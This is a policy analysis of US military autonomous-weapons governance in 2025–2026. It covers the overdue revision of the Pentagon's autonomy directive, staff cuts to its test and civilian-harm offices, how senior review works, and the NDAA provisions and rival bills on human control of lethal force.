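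The rest of the memorandum suggests which course the president would prefer. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. It also rescinds National Security Memorandum-25, which Biden signed in October 2024 (law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting governance first to putting speed first.

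Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. In his letter, Gallego (2026) set out six numbered questions and asked for answers by 26 June:

- How will the new directive prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, or by people acting on an AI system's targeting recommendations?
- Has the department assessed whether adversaries could use incidents with autonomous weapons to cost the US its access to bases and airspace in allied countries?
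- How is it balancing speed against the risk that an enemy will manipulate these systems to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths?
- What protects civilians in countries that host US forces?
- Have allies received briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory, and how often?
- Which staff are responsible for reducing civilian harm from these systems, and does the department's autonomous warfare group have any of its own?

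Most of the questions in Senator Gallego's letter present safeguards as protection for American troops and alliances, which may appeal more to a defense secretary than a humanitarian argument would. But a letter from one senator cannot delay or block a new directive. Gallego had received no reply about a week after sending it, when he spoke to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the department has also disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. That makes it hard for Congress to judge what a revision would change.

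Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that his team had drafted the current version to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to prioritize reliable weapons. Commanders do have a strong interest in weapons that hit the right target and do not hit their own side. But a weapon that is reliable for its users can still put civilians at greater risk, and in a desperate war commanders may accept a less reliable weapon rather than have none. Horowitz also said that Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions to use force, which suggests that he did not want to rely on the military's incentives alone.

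On the public evidence, the 2023 directive remains in force and the update the president ordered is overdue. On 13 August 2026, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War still listed the directive under its 2023 date, with no amendment. The list's column for related memos was blank for the directive, but it showed a 2025 memo for the charter of the chief digital and AI officer, whose office the department moved that year. No updated directive had appeared by early December, three months after the deadline. The department may have changed its rules in an unpublished memo, and NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex.

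### How practice has moved without a new text

The military has expanded its use of AI and its plans for autonomous weapons under the existing directive. In January 2026 Hegseth issued a memo calling for an "AI-first" force. In November he issued guidance to reform the lengthy approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of those weapons may already be exempt from senior review because they defend bases against incoming aircraft under an operator's supervision.

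The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is a larger step. It would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star commander, and its leaders want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A memo of 30 November 2026 sets dates for choosing that commander, creating careers in robotics and asking Congress for new purchasing powers. If Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. None of the milestones Vincent reports concerns the autonomy directive. The people building the command may expect to work under a revised directive, but they are going ahead without waiting for the revision.

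The directive does not cover some of the most important uses of AI. It applies to weapon systems, and the 2023 revision expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends targets to a planning staff may therefore be exempt, even if people then attack those targets with ordinary missiles. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says the department used many such systems to plan strikes in the 2026 war with Iran. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped organize 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. This use of AI drew scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The reports do not establish whether AI played any part in choosing the school as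 a target.

A human can formally approve each of these attacks and still have little time to question the recommendation. Horowitz considers this a more serious danger than killer drones. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview with him, describes the risk as generals trusting their dashboards too much. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system. That would bring planning tools under the directive, but it would also subject far more systems to its rules, which an administration in a hurry is unlikely to welcome.

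A defense official repeated to NOTUS the mistaken claim that the directive requires a human in the loop. Such statements can still restrain the military if officers believe them and act on them. But a future leader could drop the practice of keeping a human in the loop just by reading the directive correctly.

### Well protected, or easy to live with?

A rule may last because it is hard to remove or because nobody has much reason to remove it. Suppose a rule hinders a new leader's plans by an amount b, and removing it would cause an amount c of staff work, criticism and trouble with allies. A leader who weighs only these two things will drop the rule if b is greater than c. If the rule survives, we learn only that b was no greater than c, which can be true of a strict rule that is hard to remove or a weak rule that is easy to remove.

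The directive has little formal protection but some informal protection. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and Scharre writes that changing it would have been very significant. Diplomats would have to explain such a change to allies, and senators such as Gallego would object. These consequences may help explain why every version has kept the phrase.

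But the directive has also imposed little burden. It bans nothing, exempts many defensive systems and lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review. According to Human Rights Watch, a department spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through that review. New leaders had little reason to attack a policy that had not stopped or delayed any known weapon in its first six years.

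The history of individual clauses partly supports this explanation. The vague standard of human judgment survived word for word, while officials relaxed or deleted several specific limits, including the rule on lost communications and the narrow exemption for defensive weapons. But the 2023 revision also added geographic limits, reviews of modified weapons and wider testing duties, and it kept the requirement for senior review of lethal autonomous weapons that target people. Leaders who kept only what was easy would not have accepted these provisions, which take time and money to follow. However, none of the provisions rules out a weapon that senior officials want.

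By comparison, the framework that Biden's administration issued with his 2024 memorandum did contain prohibitions, including one on removing humans from critical steps in presidential decisions about nuclear weapons. Trump rescinded the memorandum and its guidance together after 19 months. This is only weak evidence that stricter rules attract repeal, because the memorandum was also a prominent policy of a rival president, while Trump's own appointees had already worked under the autonomy directive for four years. He might have rescinded a Biden memorandum with no prohibitions just as quickly.

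Another possibility is that the directive lasted because directives usually do. Of the 46 current directives in the 3000 series, 29 date from before Trump's first inauguration, although many have since been amended. They cover subjects as varied as personnel recovery and electronic warfare, and most have never attracted much public attention. The list omits cancelled directives, so it can't be used to calculate a survival rate, but it does show that a text can outlast three changes of president without being especially popular or well protected.

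The burden of a rule can also grow while its wording stays the same. In 2012 the military had few weapons that needed senior review. If it now buys autonomous weapons in large numbers, the same requirement will apply to many more programs and cause more delay. The timing of the 2026 order fits this account, since the president asked for a new version of the directive just as autonomous weapons were becoming central to the department's plans. But NSPM-11 also directed agencies to update all their relevant AI policies, so the new version may have been requested only as part of a wider overhaul.

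The missed deadline is also ambiguous. Officials may be defending the current safeguards during internal review, which would suggest the directive is better protected than it seems. Or leaders may feel no urgency because the current text isn't stopping them. The new command's progress makes the second explanation more likely, though the department has not explained the delay.

The directive survived more because it imposed little burden than because it was strongly protected. Routine helped it through 2017, and diplomacy helped preserve its best-known phrase. The next version will be a harder test. If leaders who want to field autonomous weapons quickly still keep senior review for those that kill people, the requirement has more support than its history so far shows.

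Weak rules can still be useful. The 2023 text requires officials to record why they consider a weapon exempt, and an inspector or a later administration can check those records. But a policy designer who wants a strict rule to last must also make it harder to remove. A ban added to the directive would place a greater burden on the next secretary, who could repeal it just as easily unless someone outside the department had a say.

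## Records of the offices that review and test autonomous weapons

Senior review is the directive's main check on autonomous weapons that can kill people. The officials who conduct it rely on other offices for test results, legal opinions and knowledge of how weapons harm civilians. Two of those offices lost more than half their staff in 2025, although the laws and policies that set out their duties stayed in force.

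### How senior review works

The Department of Defense gives program managers a flowchart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. An autonomous weapon needs it if nobody has approved that weapon before. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

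- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and that target objects rather than people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and target only objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as electronic jamming

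The last three exemptions depend on how the military intends to use the weapon. A commander who wants to use an exempt defensive system to attack must get approval first.

For all other autonomous weapons, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve both formal development and fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding, so any one of these officials can block a weapon.

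| Subject | What reviewers verify before development | What reviewers verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls and its training allow it |
| Time and area of an attack | The weapon will stay within the intended limits, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | The design and plan for use account for it | No separate item |
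| Failures and tampering | The design minimizes them | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for new causes of failure |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have covered realistic conditions and shown that programmers can correct the software quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and the controls are easy to understand |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | The weapon's use will follow them |
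| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review mostly covers designs and plans, and the second covers results. Research and early prototypes need no approval, because formal development usually begins only after a preliminary design review. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

The directive lets the deputy secretary waive both reviews in cases of "urgent military need", but it does not define that phrase or set an end date for a waiver. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate testing rules, so the armed services would still have to test a weapon that skipped senior review.

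### What the public knows about the reviews

The department has disclosed almost nothing about how it uses this procedure. The 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed senior review is still the clearest information. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* quotes a senior defense expert who said in August 2023 that "we have started that process" and that the details were classified. A month later, a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. When the reporter asked whether the department had assessed any autonomous weapon at all, the spokesperson had nothing to add and gave no reason.

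The public record does not name any weapon that officials have approved, rejected or exempted by waiver under the directive. Replicator, a program Hicks launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, shows how little outsiders can infer. Hicks said Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, but the department would not say whether any of them needed review.

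This secrecy limits what anyone can claim about the review's effect. Suppose an outsider is unsure whether it restrains the military. By Bayes' rule, the department's silence should change the odds as follows:

P(restrains | silence) / P(does not | silence) = P(restrains) / P(does not) × P(silence | restrains) / P(silence | does not)

If the department would stay silent whether or not its reviews work, its silence is not evidence either way. Reviewers may have rejected several dangerous designs, approved everything they saw, or seen very little because most weapons were exempt. Also, if a new deputy secretary began granting waivers routinely, only people with access to classified information would know.

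Keeping some of this secret makes sense, because naming a weapon under review could reveal a capability to an enemy. But annual totals of weapons reviewed, approved, rejected and waived would reveal much less, and the department released a total in 2019, which was zero. Even totals would miss weapons that designers changed to pass review or to avoid it.

### The test office

The Pentagon's independent test office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, left a better public record. Congress created it in 1983 after weapons such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed embarrassingly, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO. Under the autonomy directive, the office sets standards for realistic testing and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them.

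In a memo dated 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. A defense official told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order. Hegseth also told the office to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, and to carry out its "core statutory function" with the remaining staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a loss of nearly 100 civilian posts, a higher figure that may include vacancies.

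The office's budget is also at risk. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a June 2025 news report that the department would cut that budget by 80 percent. The department's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut it by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The two figures may use different baselines, and Congress decides how much the office receives.

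A Senate committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to examine the reorganization. GAO found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, that the staffing changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing for 173 weapon programs. That is an average of fewer than two programs per staff member before the cuts and nearly four after. The load on reviewers is higher than this average because some staff do administrative work. Breaking Defense, citing the audit, reported that some reviewers now handle programs in areas of warfare they do not know well.

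The office also oversees few of the weapons programs on the military's fast-track purchasing route. In fiscal year 2024 it received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of these programs. By February 2026 it covered only 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The 2025 cuts had removed 99 programs of various kinds from its oversight list, POGO found.

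The armed services must still test an autonomous weapon that is not on the test office's oversight list, but the office does not independently evaluate it. If the weapon is also exempt from senior review, the service that wants to buy it may be the only body judging whether its tests were good enough.

The office formally kept its director, its legal mandate and all its duties under the directive. In mid-2026 it was still overseeing weapon tests, but it had too few people to examine them as closely as before.

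### The civilian harm program

The Pentagon's program for reducing civilian harm, which covers all kinds of weapons, had more legal protection than the autonomy directive but lost even more of its capacity. Some of its staff acted as "red teams" that challenged planned strikes by looking for mistakes such as a misidentified target. That work becomes more important as software recommends more targets.

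Two laws support the program. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019 requires a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. The NDAA for fiscal year 2023 requires the secretary of defense to operate a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The department's own plan, published in August 2022, set out 133 actions to complete by the end of fiscal year 2025.

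The program was making progress before the administration changed. The department's inspector general found that officials had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025 (DoD OIG, 2026). But hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, after which it stopped meeting.

Early in 2025 Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to cut the civilian-protection program's staff by 65 percent, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the program. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that nine commanders chose the mildest cut. The other two, responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations, rejected all three options and asked to keep the full program. The acting secretary of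 the Army, a civilian, favored abolishing the program and called it redundant.

The department asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law requiring the center. A year later the law was still in force, and Hegseth had announced no decision on the program. But much of the program had already stopped working. DoD OIG found that one command had given up most of its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025. An official at another command did not want to spend resources on a program that might soon change. The Army stopped paying for a database that the center needed for three of the nine purposes set out in law.

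| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff across the program | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Staff at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East | 16 | 1 |
| Staff at the center | 40 | 9 |

The first two rows come from Defense One, and their later figures describe the program when the war with Iran began in 2026. The center's numbers come from an unreleased Pentagon report described in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Officials told Turse that the center still had nine people in July 2026. Before the cuts, the center cost about $7 million a year and the whole program about $80 million.

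Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the inspector general that the department was complying with both laws because it had named the senior official required by one and still had full-time staff at the center, as required by the other. The inspector general replied that the official must also oversee compliance with a detailed policy and that the center has specific tasks to perform. Colby would not agree to draw up a plan for meeting those duties. Wes Bryant, a former official at the center, told Turse that the department kept the center mainly so it could claim to be following the law.

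This dispute matters for autonomous weapons because Colby's office is also responsible for the autonomy directive, and he takes part in both stages of senior review. If he read that directive the same way, three signatures might satisfy it, however little evidence the reviewers had seen.

The inspector general was more cautious than some critics. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* describes the findings as violations of law, but DoD OIG concluded only that the department "may not comply" with the policy the law requires. It is also unclear how many deaths the cuts caused. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed by US operations in 2025, excluding strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War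 Casualties*, that the program would almost certainly have reduced the toll. That is plausible, but the number of strikes and the rules for approving them also changed. It is uncertain whether a larger staff would have caught the outdated data reportedly behind the strike on the Iranian school.

The program may recover in part. In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, 35 percent of the original number, and moving the center from the Army to the Joint Staff. His proposal is close to the option nine commanders had picked more than a year earlier. Defense officials credited the commanders with saving the program, and Congress had also applied pressure. The department was still considering the proposal at the end of August, according to WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026), and no announcement of a restoration had appeared by early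 December. In September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian protection group it had co-founded (Allam and Rose, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, 2026).

The law did keep the center in existence, so a later secretary could rebuild it without asking Congress for a new mandate. It also gave the inspector general a standard for judging the department. But it did not protect the staff, the database or the committee meetings.

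### Military lawyers

Military lawyers review whether a new weapon is lawful and advise commanders on particular strikes. The autonomy directive requires them to assess each weapon against domestic and international law, including the law of war. For weapons that need senior review, they do this twice, in coordination with the department's general counsel.

Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025 and said he did not want lawyers to act as roadblocks. He could replace them but not abolish their posts, which exist by statute. Lawyers can still object to a weapon, but those who saw their superiors lose their jobs may be less willing to.

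Hegseth's memo of 5 November 2026 on counter-drone weapons kept legal reviews mandatory but changed the process around them. Officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. Vincent reports that completed legal reviews now go to the general counsel through that task force's own legal adviser. An earlier version of the memo sent them to a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems, who would also have helped coordinate a review before fielding. The corrected version removed both of the deputy's roles without explanation.

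The change means that an adviser inside a body charged with moving quickly handles the legal reviews before the department's top lawyer sees them, though it could be a minor correction to an organization chart.

Lawyers may also have less influence over strikes. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that the administration had lowered the level of authorization needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. If lower-ranking officers can approve more attacks, fewer will reach senior lawyers. The department does not publish how often its lawyers object to a weapon or a strike, so nobody outside it can tell how well legal review still worked in late 2026.

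### New organizations built for speed

While these offices shrank, the department created others to get drones and autonomous weapons to troops faster. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over the work of Replicator in 2025, and the counter-drone task force, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, began work that August. In June 2026 Hegseth added a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, whose office covers both drones and defenses against them. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that he created the post by memo. As the title "direct reporting portfolio manager" suggests, the post sits outside the usual purchasing hierarchy.

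The largest of these projects is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reported that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. Owen West, a Marine veteran and former energy trader who was running the department's innovation unit, leads the team setting it up and reports directly to Hegseth. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces quickly while "winning the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy's losses should cost more than those of the United States. The mission statement Vincent quotes does not mention testing or review.

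The new command would have some of the powers of an armed service, but the autonomy directive might not require it to submit its weapons for senior review. The Department of Defense gives that responsibility to the service secretaries, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defense agencies. Other combatant commanders must use weapons as approved, but the directive does not require them to submit new ones. Unless the overdue update adds the new command to the list, reviewers may see its weapons only if a service or agency submits them.

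Most of the new arrangements depend on individual leaders as much as the policies they may displace do. A later secretary could abolish the portfolio manager with another memo. The command could be different because, as Vincent notes, it needs authorization from Congress. If Congress authorizes it, the main organization promoting autonomous weapons would have a basis in law and a four-star commander to defend it, while senior review might still be required only by the directive.

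### The case for cutting reviews, and the critics' answer

Hegseth justified the test office cuts by citing an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", which he said slowed the delivery of the best weapons to troops (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). The armed services already test their own weapons, so some overlap with a central office is likely. Delays can also lead to deaths. Unknown operators have flown a growing number of drones over US bases, and thorough testing does not protect soldiers who are still waiting for a defense against them. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, 2026).

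In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior defense officials accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but worried about losing oversight by people who have no stake in a weapon's success. A second test is not redundant if the first tester wants the weapon to pass. Breaking Defense reported that GAO also warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". This counts against the claim that the cuts removed only duplicate work, because if they had, the remaining reviewers should have been able to cover the same programs as thoroughly as before.

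The critics have an even stronger answer on civilian harm, because it comes from the commanders the cuts were supposed to help. According to Defense One, Central Command told Hegseth's staff that the program made its forces more precise and "more lethal", and warned that cutting it would increase the risk of hitting the wrong targets. The commanders had an interest in keeping their own staff, but they also had to fight the wars, so they would have gained most from the cuts if the program had been a real obstacle.

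The old system needed reform. The civilian harm program's committee was slow to assign work, and an office that tests every weapon the same way will waste time on simple ones. A reform might have set deadlines for reviewers and matched the depth of testing to each weapon's danger. The 2025 cuts removed much of the staff who could have made these changes.

The counter-drone memo has a similar imbalance. It requires officials to record the risk of waiting, but Vincent describes no matching duty to record the risk of approving a weapon too soon. An official who rushes a faulty weapon may therefore leave no record for superiors to find, unlike one who delays a safe weapon. Recording both risks would let a later secretary see which mistake the department makes more often.

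## What Congress has written into law

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to report when officials change the autonomy directive, waive it or approve a lethal autonomous weapon, but it has not made the directive itself law. These orders are in the annual NDAAs. Each act is named for a fiscal year and usually becomes law in December of the previous calendar year, so the 2026 act dates from December 2025.

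### Duties already in force

*The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), describes most of the provisions in this table. The statement on nuclear weapons is section 1638 of the 2025 act.

| Provision | What it requires | What happens if a secretary ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 act | A briefing to the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, with reasons | The change still takes effect |
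| 2025 act, autonomous weapons | Yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys, including those with a waiver | The weapons stay in service |
| 2025 act, nuclear weapons | No specific action; it declares a US policy | Nobody has missed a deadline or broken a ban |
| 2026 act, section 1061 | Written notice to the committees within 30 days of a waiver | The waiver stands |
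| 2026 act, section 1533 | A standard way to assess AI models by June 2027, and assessments of major systems by January 2028 | The systems keep running |
| 2026 act, section 1535 | A steering committee on advanced AI, and a report by 31 January 2027 | Congress gets no report, and the committee expires at the end of 2027 |

The department has 30 days after changing the directive to report the change, so Congress may learn of a weaker rule only after it is in force. The overdue update would be the first change since this reporting duty began. A secretary who suspended part of the directive by memo might also argue that the directive had not changed and that no briefing was due.

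Section 1061 is more demanding. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long officials expect the waiver to last. It must also be unclassified, although the department can add a classified annex. This makes waivers hard to hide from Congress, but the department does not have to publish the notices it sends to committees. The law sets no limit on how long a waiver can last. Basumallik and colleagues point out that officials need not tell Congress when a waiver runs past its expected end, and that old waivers may not appear in the yearly reports.

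The nuclear provision is the weakest of the six. It states that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Because it uses "should" rather than "shall", it expresses a policy without creating a legal duty. It therefore would not prohibit a president from automating part of the launch process, even if doing so conflicted with that policy.

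The AI Futures Steering Committee is supposed to prepare the department for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it. They must propose a policy for evaluating and governing such systems, with safeguards that "maintain appropriate human decision-making". But Congress gave the committee no staff or money of its own and required it to meet only once every three months. Even if the department set it up by the 1 April 2026 deadline, it might meet just three or four times before its report is due. By the end of June, no public document showed that the committee existed. Senator Jim Banks had written to Hegseth in March asking for a briefing on the plans. Basumallik and colleagues argue that sustained interest from even one member of Congress could keep such a committee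 from becoming a formality.

The section on assessing AI models has more structure because it requires the responsible team to brief Congress within 30 days of each major milestone. Its main weakness is its definition of a major system, which covers only systems with at least 500 users in the department each year and excludes those still in research or testing. A targeting tool used by 40 planners would not count as a major system, even if they planned many strikes with it.

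### The Senate committee's text for 2027

On 10 June 2026, five days after the president ordered a new directive, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 act that goes much further. According to the Arms Control Association, its rules on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted those rules. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

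The committee kept the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added a second standard. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft then spells out what weapons need in order to meet these standards:

- human operators can supervise the weapon
- someone can intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control
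- operators receive enough data to monitor the weapon
- the system keeps records of the data and logic it used to select targets

Some of this repeats the directive, but the supervision requirement may be stricter. The directive lets senior officials approve a weapon that nobody can supervise after launch, while the Senate text, read literally, would not allow that.

The draft would also write senior review into law, so a secretary could no longer abolish it on their own. It sets criteria for testing and makes the Pentagon's test office, which lost about half its staff in 2025, responsible for checking that weapons work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". A new repository would collect data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The data could be especially useful after turnover, because new leaders would have evidence of which weapons had gone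 wrong even if the people who remembered the incidents had left.

On nuclear weapons, the committee replaced "should" with a ban on the department using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought this in 2023. The ban would not stop the department from using AI to choose nuclear targets or to advise a president to launch.

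A second ban is weaker than it sounds because the department would usually decide what it covers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would forbid using AI or autonomy to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", so whether a weapon breaks the rule depends on what counts as appropriate. The draft would also bar the military from using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

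The committee also wants to require a command for robotics and autonomous systems. If both provisions became law, the organization that promotes autonomous weapons and the review that restrains them would have the same legal standing.

### The House text and the rival bills

The House version leaves most of the substance to the department. It would give the secretary a year to update policy on autonomous weapons, including the directive, compared with the president's 90 days. The new policy would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility" and include procedures for identifying who authorizes, supervises and ends each use of force.

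The House text is broader than the directive in one respect, because it covers "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous ones, and so could apply to software that recommends targets to human planners. But preserving existing responsibility may change little in practice. A commander who approves hundreds of recommended targets in a day is already responsible for each of them. The House text would make it easier to identify that commander afterward, but it would not give them more time to check each target.

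Democratic senators, including Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin, introduced several stricter bills around the same time. The committee adopted substantial parts of Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which supplied the second standard in its draft. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his provision as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals.

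| Proposal | Who answers for the use of force | Who approves a weapon or system |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | Commanders and operators | The officials who conduct senior review now |
| House | Commanders or operators whom the department must be able to identify | Left to the department's updated policy |
| Schiff | One designated commander for each attack or class of attacks | Senior officials, before development and again before fielding |
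| Gillibrand | Decision-makers whom the secretary names to Congress | One official, at least an under secretary or the vice chairman |

Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would restrict weapons the most. It would restore the rule on lost communications that the department dropped in 2023 and extend it from semi-autonomous weapons to autonomous ones. An uncrewed weapon that lost contact could attack only targets a human had already selected. Enemy jamming is one of the main reasons armed forces want autonomy, so this clause would rule out some of the weapons they want most. The bill also requires the designated commander to exercise "control", the word that US diplomats have resisted in international talks. But it awkwardly defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, who may be far removed from the attack.

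Schiff's bill would also guard against turnover. It would require weapons to meet the department's AI ethical principles and its 2022 plan for responsible AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025", less than three weeks before the second Trump administration began. A later secretary could revise those documents after giving the public 30 days' notice, but weapons would still have to meet the old versions. Congress could use the same method to protect other policies without writing new technical rules.

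Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would classify several uses of AI as high-consequence, including autonomous weapons, target recommendations and some cyber operations. For each use, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the department had taken steps such as testing the system under realistic conditions, completing a legal review and setting procedures for overriding it. The secretary would have to notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment or, in extraordinary circumstances, up to 48 hours afterward with an explanation.

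This would give Congress a chance to object before a system is in use, which no current law does. But the duty applies to the first deployment of a "category" of AI application, and autonomous weapons are a single category in the bill. A secretary could notify Congress about one weapon and then claim that later ones need no notice. The bill also requires the steps only "as appropriate to the application", so the approving official decides how much testing is enough.

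### How far the 2027 act has got

None of these proposals was law by 7 December 2026. The leaders of the House Armed Services Committee released draft provisions on 26 May (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The Senate committee formally reported its bill on 15 June, but the bill stalled in the full Senate on 14 July (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Most Democrats opposed it because of the war with Iran. House Republicans had also arranged to attach it to a disputed voter identification bill.

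By December, Senate leaders wanted to combine the act with a measure to keep the government open after 11 December. Majority Leader John Thune said the act was in good enough shape to pass if it were attached to another bill, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. But the parties still disagreed over military funding and whether to block money for offensive operations against Iran. Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* on 7 December that negotiators had ended the weekend without a deal and that the text was likely to appear that day. No final text was public, so nobody outside the negotiations could tell which AI clauses remained.

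AI had little to do with these delays. Advocates of AI limits use the NDAA because Congress passes one every year, but unrelated disputes between the parties can then delay their proposals. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to put strong limits in the act. If the act does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the bills will expire and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then lead the House, which may make stricter rules more likely, though the president could still veto them.

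### Where a statute still depends on leaders

When Congress writes a rule into statute, a secretary can no longer repeal it alone, but often still decides what it means, whom to exempt and how much to spend on carrying it out.

The Senate draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal standard without defining the term or setting a minimum level. "Ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems," Tsotniashvili, an expert, told Small Wars Journal (2026) about similar wording in the president's memorandum. Some argue that designers can build the necessary checks into the weapon itself, and a secretary who agrees could call a level of judgment appropriate even if no human makes a decision during the attack. The draft's list of design features therefore matters more than its general phrases, because an inspector can test whether a weapon has a feature such as a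 way to end an attack.

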